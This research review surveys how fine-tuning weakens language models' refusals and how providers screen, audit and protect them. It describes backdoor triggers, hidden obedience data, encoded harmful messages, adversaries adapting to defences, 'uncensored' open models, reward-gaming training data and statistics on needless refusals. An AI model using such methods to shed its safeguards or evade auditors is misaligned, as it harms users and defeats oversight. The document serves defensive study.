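The averaged scores worked best even though none of the four models was used to produce them. A provider may therefore be able to score a file once and reuse the scores for several models. But the scores would not reflect the provider's training settings, which can greatly change how much safety is lost.

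Removing data also makes a model less useful. On a general test of usefulness, removing examples at random lowered the four models' scores by 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points. The four rival screening methods lowered them by 1.9 to 2.8 points, so the examples they removed seem to have been slightly more useful than average. Screening with averaged scores lowered test results by only 0.4 to 0.5 points. These losses are small, but the dataset was broad, and a customer with a narrow purpose could lose more. For the poison-control line, for example, screening might remove the answers the model was meant to learn.

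Wu, Qi and colleagues also tried keeping every example but not training on its riskiest passages. Compared with removing whole examples, this worked better for Phi-3-medium, lowering its attack success rate to 17.1%, but slightly worse for Qwen3-4B, lowering its rate to 16.2%.

Screening also removes a lot of data relative to the safety it gains. Reddy and colleagues discarded about 188,000 examples to achieve SafeTulu's modest improvements. Many of those examples were probably harmless in effect, because gradient similarity is a rough guide. Its AUC was only 0.684 in the maths test that the team used to choose its settings.

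### Effects that come from the whole dataset

The gradient score is also limited because it uses the model's weights before training. The predicted effect of a file is therefore the sum of the effects of its examples, so adding examples that have no effect of their own should not change the prediction.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that data with no visible effect on its own can change a model's behavior when mixed with other data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and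 never when it didn't.

The extra training steps did not cause the German answers. Training on the original 5,000 lists for just as long still produced no German answers, and training on twenty times as many of these lists produced at most 4.0% German answers.

The researchers' explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous. All of them involve both a number task and the name Michael, and the model tends to link German to the task. The added lists have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the name is

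L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ is the number of original examples, n꜀ is the number added, and q is how closely the added examples match the originals, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched lists raises it to 0.76. (The team chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the formula.)

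The effect extended beyond language to an experiment in which the original examples showed a model gaming the criteria for a task, under a system prompt that asked it to do so. Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The rate was 15.7% when the model's own ordinary answers made up 80% of a dataset of the same size. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate hardly changed. These are the highest rates reached during each run, so the rates at the end of training may have been lower.

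A provider that pulled the suspicious examples out of such a file and tried them separately would find almost nothing. But the added data usually had to resemble the original. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the added number lists with Alpaca, the German answers disappeared. They also used two small language models and purpose-built data, and did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiment with alarming words provides similar evidence for refusals. The damage depended on whether the words always appeared in the same place. A single example from one version would look much like a single example from the other, because the difference is in the pattern across examples.

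### Customers who try to get past the screening

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking training examples and later requests one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse, because a customer can fine-tune a model for harmful use with examples that each look unsuspicious on their own.

Tests on public datasets can't measure how well screening scores would work against someone who wants a model with weaker refusals and could change the file until it passes. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue that defences against malicious fine-tuning fail once the adversary adapts to them. This matters less for honest customers, who have no reason to hide anything. A score that works on Alpaca might also work on a real recipe file, although the weak results on specialised data leave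 that uncertain.

### An agent that audits the whole job

A provider could instead examine the training file and the finished model together. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to do this in October 2025. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with access to tools, could read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It chose what to investigate, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a job as adversarial if its score reached a chosen threshold.

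They tested the agent on eight models fine-tuned with published attacks. Two attacks taught a model to comply under a particular system prompt, and two taught it to exchange encoded harmful messages. One hid a few obedience conversations in HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset. Two used insecure code, one of them with a trigger phrase, and the last used number lists written by a misaligned model. Basic moderation does not detect these attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about a tenth of HelpSteer, but none of the flagged examples belonged to the attack.

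Five more models served as benign cases. Their training data was Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein sequences paired with diseases, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code labelled as educational. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows how often the agent flagged the adversarial models at three limits on the false positive rate.

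| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Its own questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and tailored requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
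| Data, questions and summaries of the data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All of these except standard requests | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data was the agent's most useful single source. The agent used it to work out what to test, such as a phrase that might trigger bad behaviour or a system prompt that might switch off refusals. It could then tailor the standard harmful requests to include that phrase or prompt. Summaries of the data helped it find the few bad examples hidden in a large file, which it could easily miss when reading one example at a time. Running code helped it write and read the coded messages.

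The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, depends on allowing one false positive, since there were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools. If the researchers had allowed none, the same agent would have detected only 6.2%. The agent with tailored requests but no summaries or code detected 45.3% with no false positives, which might suit a provider better.

One false alarm in 100 audits is weak evidence that the true rate is 1%. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be more than 5%, and they weren't fully independent because they covered only five models. The researchers also picked the best set of tools using the same audits that measured its performance, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

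The agent caught every kind of attack at least once at the 1% limit, but it caught the number lists least often. In one published report on the model trained on those lists, it gave a risk score of 6, partly because of faults it had also seen in the original model. So it may sometimes have flagged a compromised model because of faults that the fine-tuning didn't cause.

The researchers ran ten audits with only the data and questions, then gave the results to another agent that could investigate further before deciding. This detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit of this kind took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Running ten or more audits would be affordable for a job of that price, but not for a very cheap one.

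The choice of auditor mattered too. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at the 1% limit, while Claude detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 gave benign models suitably low scores but failed to draw out the harmful behaviour that would have exposed the attacks. A customer who knows about the auditor could also fill a file with material to distract or mislead it. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they thought a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

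### Why benign fine-tuning was hard to classify

The agent sometimes gave benign models high scores because it had found real weaknesses in them. The model trained on protein data, which scored 6 in the published reports, answered questions about weaponising proteins that the original model had refused. The Kashmiri model, which scored 4, tried to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri, though mostly with gibberish.

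The Alpaca results are the most relevant to harmless-looking data. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the standard requests, up from 5.3% for the original, a difference of six or seven answers. Many of the harmful answers were borderline, such as stock predictions. The agent gave the model a risk score of 2. In another audit, the agent disguised a request for ways to destroy property by shifting the letters. The original model decoded the request and refused it, while the fine-tuned model supplied a list.

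Egler and colleagues counted a high score for any of these models as a false positive, because the training data was not meant to do harm. But their stated goal was to avoid disrupting legitimate customers unless fine-tuning had accidentally made a model harmful, so a provider might want the protein model flagged. The 56.2% therefore measures how well the agent recognised deliberate attacks, not how well it would detect an ordinary file that had weakened a model's refusals.

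Slight damage is also hard to detect because almost any model will answer some harmful request if the auditor tries hard enough. A more capable auditing agent finds more failures in both benign and adversarial models. To tell them apart, it has to judge whether the fine-tuned model is meaningfully worse than the original, and a few extra borderline answers are weak evidence of that.

### How many flags would be correct?

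Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are attacks. An auditor with a 56.2% detection rate catches about 6 of the attacks and misses about 4. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 other jobs. The share of flags that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = (0.001 × 0.562) / (0.001 × 0.562 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05

where p is the share of jobs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Only about 1 flag in 20 would be right. If the provider rejected every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

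The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the number of attacks and the false positive rate, and outsiders know neither. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were attacks, more than a third of the flags would be correct. If there were 10 attacks but the false positive rate were 5%, only about 1 flag in 90 would be. Lowering the false positive rate usually helps more than catching a few more attacks. With 10 attacks, even if the auditor caught all of them, only about 1 flag in 11 would be correct if it still flagged 1% of honest jobs.

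Another kind of model audit had a somewhat higher false-alarm rate. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested its method on 48 models fine-tuned on clean data. In three runs with different random seeds, it wrongly flagged one, two and one of them, or 2.8% overall. Three of the four false alarms were for the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to one task. Running the audit again would not have cleared this model, because the method repeatedly mistook that harmless pattern for a sign of poisoning.

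A provider could still use the flags to decide which jobs a person should review, and about 106 reviews for 10,000 jobs seems manageable. The calculation counts a flag as correct only if the job was a deliberate attack. Accidental loss of safety is probably much more common, so some of the 100 flags counted as wrong might be for models that had become less safe.

### What a test can miss

Testing the finished model removes the need to predict how examples will combine or which training settings will make them dangerous. But Egler and colleagues' audits show how much the test result depends on the form of the requests. The table gives harmful response rates from individual audit reports.

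| Training data | Ordinary form | Form suggested by the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience conversations | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| The same kind of conversations, as 1% of a larger file | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Insecure code with a trigger phrase | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Messages in one of the codes | 14.3% | 34.7% |

A provider that allowed up to 5% harmful answers and tested with only ordinary requests would approve the second model. A model trained on an honest customer's file is easier to test, because nobody has tried to hide the file's effect. If fine-tuning on recipes has weakened a model's refusals, plain harmful requests will often reveal it, as long as they cover the affected topics and languages.

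Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a model would give harmful answers to 2% of possible requests, 30 random requests have about a 55% chance of producing no harmful answers, while 300 would almost always produce at least one. In tests with 30 prompts, *CANARY* (2026) could detect harmful medical advice from a model's answers only once such advice made up 7.5% of the training data.

A provider can look for signs of harmful training in a model's weights as well as in its answers. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes models that produced harmful output at least 99.7% of the time when a prompt contained a trigger, but at most 0.5% of the time without it, so an ordinary test without the trigger would have found almost nothing. Comparing a model's weight changes with those from known harmful and benign training distinguished harmfully trained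 models from benign ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995) when harmful examples made up 5% of the data.

That method might not work for harmless-looking data. Wang, Hu and colleagues' dataset looked harmless but weakened refusals, and the overall weight changes it caused were barely more like those from harmful training than the changes from ordinary data were.

### How reliable are post-training checks?

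The same model can get different results when a provider repeats the test, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues found that scores from five repeated tests varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another. A model close to the pass threshold could therefore pass or fail by chance. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average with this randomness switched on, so testing without it could understate the risk to users.

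A model can also fail a safety test because it has become bad at answering rather than unsafe, as happened with the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions. The harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for the larger Qwen3 model and from 27.0% to 48.7% for the smaller one. A provider relying on those scores would block a customer whose model mostly replied "C". The researchers recommend also measuring whether the answers are coherent.

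In the same study, safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then partly recovered. This is another reason to test any copies of the model saved earlier in training that customers can use.

Developers' complaints suggest that OpenAI's checks have been inconsistent. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had a model fail after an identical job had passed. Another developer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after accepting it, though that block came from the check on the data file. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, and the results could also have changed for a good reason, such as a stricter test.

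In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* (2026), a developer reports that the internal error that stopped the GPT-4.1 mini job described earlier also stopped three jobs on two other base models. According to the post, several customers with unrelated, harmless datasets had the same problem in February 2026, until OpenAI's test began working again.

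## What can a provider do besides screening data?

A provider can also protect a model's refusals without identifying the examples that weaken them. It can add safety examples to the customer's file, limit how much training changes the model, filter the finished model's inputs and outputs, or restrict who may fine-tune which models.

### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can add refusals to the training data. Without them, the fine-tuning loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 harmful questions from a public dataset, reworded them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained three models on the mixtures. Responses became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples,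 and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the data).

Adding safety examples did not make the models worse on standard tests. On yes-or-no reading questions, the smaller LLaMA model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000, it gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 questions that sounded harmful but weren't, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

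These models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment showed that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse. It did not test whether they can preserve refusals a model already has. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained on requests phrased as instructions.

In August 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested the idea on aligned models and the kind of data a customer might upload. They used seven tasks, including school maths, medical questions, code and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from one of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, and the team picked them either at random or with a scoring method of its own. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets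 of harmful requests:

| Model | No safety examples | Aegis, random | Aegis, chosen | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 88.3% | 62.4% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding nothing, and nearly tripled Llama-3's rate. The researchers blame low-quality examples in the dataset. So a provider that mixed in a public safety dataset without testing it first could make the problem worse.

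The scoring method assumes that a model learns little from a refusal it would have given anyway. For each harmful request x, the researchers have the model write its own answer and compute

score = R(x, safe answer) − R(x, model's own answer)

where R measures how much closer the model's internal state is to its average state for known refusals than to its average for known harmful answers. They average R over all the model's layers. A high score means that the model's own answer falls well short of the refusal in the dataset.

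The score was responsible for only part of the improvement on BeaverTails. The researchers used it to choose among harmful requests paired with refusals, but drew the random examples from the whole dataset. They also tried a method from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which keeps only such pairs and spreads them evenly over different kinds of harm. This lowered Llama-3's rate from 59.2% with random examples to 27.9%, about two-thirds of the improvement achieved with the score. The rate was still higher than with no safety examples. The method had worked well in the 2025 study, where adding 150 examples gave a harm score of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for random examples and 2.37 for none.

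The results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The chosen Aegis examples cut Llama-3's rate from 31.0% to 0.9% when the task was GSM8K maths, but only from 28.5% to 15.0% for code and from 14.0% to 10.6% for translation. Random Aegis examples cut Mistral's rate after training on code only from 81.9% to 80.7%. Safety examples written as ordinary chat may help less when a model is learning a very different kind of text.

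Most models did their task about as well with the safety examples as without, usually within two percentage points. The chosen BeaverTails examples lowered Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K a little more, from 54.4% to 51.2%.

Needless refusals are a bigger problem. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the GSM8K data, the safer models generally refused harmless requests more often. In some cases, a larger share of Aegis examples also made the attack success rate rise again, perhaps because the model fitted the particular risks in those examples too closely.

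A provider can reduce needless refusals by also training the model on helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this in training devoted to safety, using one harmless look-alike for each harmful request. In a model with 8 billion weights, refusals of plain harmless requests fell from 32–36% to 14–17%, but the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. Refusing one harmless request in seven would still annoy most customers, though mixing in 1% safety examples should cause fewer needless refusals than a full course of safety training.

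For the poison-control line, added refusals could work against the purpose of fine-tuning, which is to get the model to answer worried callers. The provider would need to include questions like the callers' among the harmless look-alikes, which requires knowing what the customer wants.

A provider can also run safety training after training on the customer's data. Stanford HAI suggested in 2024 that providers repeat the base model's safety training on each fine-tuned version. Experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues support this, since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after training on 100 Alpaca examples. But the customer's data would no longer be the last thing the model was trained on, and the provider would have to check that the model still did the customer's task.

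### Limiting how far training moves the model

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the aim of safe fine-tuning as a constrained problem:

minimise the task loss at θ, subject to ASR(θ; H) ≤ ε

Here ASR is the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests H, and ε is the highest rate the provider will accept. Enforcing this limit directly would be slow, because the model would have to answer the harmful requests repeatedly during training while a judge rated its answers. Practical methods therefore constrain something easier to compute. Some freeze the layers that seem most important for safety, and others restrict the directions the weights can move in.

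Another approach is to add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + β · D(original model, fine-tuned model)

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that when the training data was harmful, the model lost its refusals under a weak penalty and couldn't learn the task under a strong one.

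In the egg example, the model has to move away from "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" to start its answer with "About", and a uniform penalty discourages this as much as it discourages moving away from "I cannot". The proposed remedy is to penalise changes heavily only for tokens that matter to refusal. This resembles the 2024 experiment in which Qi, Panda and colleagues protected the opening of each answer, with mixed results on harmless data.

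There is less evidence on harmless customer data than for safety examples. *RefusalGuard* reports good safety and maths results for such data, but only from one dataset and two models, with 2 and 8 billion weights. Springer and colleagues' theory is another reason for caution, because if training gradually bends towards the sensitive directions, a method that identifies those directions once, before training, might protect the wrong ones later.

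A provider can also cap the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues trained their three models at two learning rates, one ten times the other. On most tasks, the higher rate made the models lose much more safety, but it also generally made them better at the task. An honest customer who tries both rates and keeps the more accurate model will therefore often pick the less safe one. Kim and colleagues' results on Dolly showed that safety and task performance don't always conflict, but a provider that imposed one low rate on everyone would probably make some customers' models worse.

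### Filtering requests and answers

A provider that hosts the model can also run a separate filter on its answers. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter, so the filter can still block harmful answers when the model no longer refuses harmful requests. How much this helps depends on how many harmful answers the filter misses.

Suppose the cookery assistant answers 15% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, and its filter misses 34.5% of harmful answers, the rate at which Llama Guard 3 missed harmful items in the *Safety-Flag* benchmark. The share of harmful requests that still produce a harmful answer is

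0.15 × 0.345 ≈ 0.05

The filter removes about two-thirds of the harm, but 5% is still five times the 1% rate of the original model with no filter at all. (The calculation assumes that the filter misses the fine-tuned model's answers at the benchmark rate. A harmful answer in bland language might be easier to miss.)

A filter adds computation every time the model is used, whereas safety examples add it only during training. Its false alarms also continue for as long as the model is in service. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, a cooking website that gets 10,000 harmless questions a day would lose about 100 answers daily.

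A filter that checks ordinary language may also miss encoded harmful messages, which two of the models in Egler and colleagues' audits had learned to exchange. Stanford HAI listed output filtering among possible measures in 2024 and warned that none was foolproof.

### Restricting who can fine-tune, and which models

A provider can restrict access most completely by closing self-serve fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing for other reasons. It could instead accept only organisations whose identity it has checked, or require a licence agreement with safety conditions.

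Checking customers' identities should deter people who want a model with weaker refusals, because a provider can suspend or report them. It doesn't prevent accidents, since the cookery website would pass any identity check and then upload the same 2,000 recipes. A warning might help such customers more. Stanford HAI recommended telling customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and gave the example of a company that builds a school app without realising that its fine-tuning has removed the safeguards.

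A provider can limit the harm a weakened model can do by restricting which models customers can fine-tune. A small model that has lost its refusals may give worse instructions for a cyberattack than the provider's best model would. But customers with difficult tasks are the most likely to need the best model, and if they can't fine-tune it, they may go to a competitor or train a model themselves.

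### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on their own machine, where they can leave out the safety examples, delete the penalty from the loss and run the model without a filter. The developer can train the model carefully before release but has no technical means of enforcing any of these measures afterwards.

Many people have already used this freedom. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The count is based on tags, so we can't tell from it how many of these models are any good, or how many are variants of one another.

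Someone who wants harmful help and fails a hosted service's screening can use one of the free models instead. Strict screening therefore prevents this misuse mainly to the extent that the hosted model is more capable or easier to use than the free ones.

OpenAI measured part of that gap in August 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, it used tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time.

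That gap may since have narrowed. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so his estimate is not neutral. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that open-weight models are helping China catch up with the United States. If the gap is small, strict screening makes most sense for a provider's strongest models, because they would give a malicious customer the biggest advantage over a free open-weight model.

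Accidental damage is different, because visitors to a cookery website use whichever assistant the website gives them. If its refusals are weak, a child using it is at risk whether or not 6,500 uncensored models exist elsewhere. Measures that keep honest customers' models safe are therefore worth having however good the free models become. Very strict screening could backfire if it drives honest customers to train a downloaded model that nobody tests.

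### Who answers for a fine-tuned model?

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification is significant. The guidelines will inform enforcement but are not legally binding.

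The European Commission (2025) defines a significant modification as one that significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A business that cannot find or estimate the original figure can use a fixed threshold instead. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to qualify.

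An ordinary fine-tuning job falls far below that threshold. For a given model, the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the cookery website's file contains a million tokens and the original model learned from 15 trillion, one pass through the file takes about one fifteen-millionth of the original computation. A company that does modest fine-tuning and sells the result in its own product is responsible for that product as an AI system, but not for the underlying model, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide to the Act by the law firm CMS.

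With a hosted service, it is unclear whether the customer counts as modifying the model, because the customer chooses the data but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission says that this must be decided case by case and that control of the weights may be an important factor. It also treats later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout that life. A company such as OpenAI could therefore remain responsible for a model that became less safe after a customer fine-tuned it on recipes. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

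Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the weights, but a typical fine-tuning run would still leave them far below the one-third threshold. The original developer can put safety conditions in the licence, and the European Commission accepts proportionate ones even in licences that count as open source.

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how many refusals a model loses. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20, according to Stanford HAI. A business could argue that the rules don't cover such a small job, while a regulator could reply that the computation threshold is only indicative and that the risk changed significantly.
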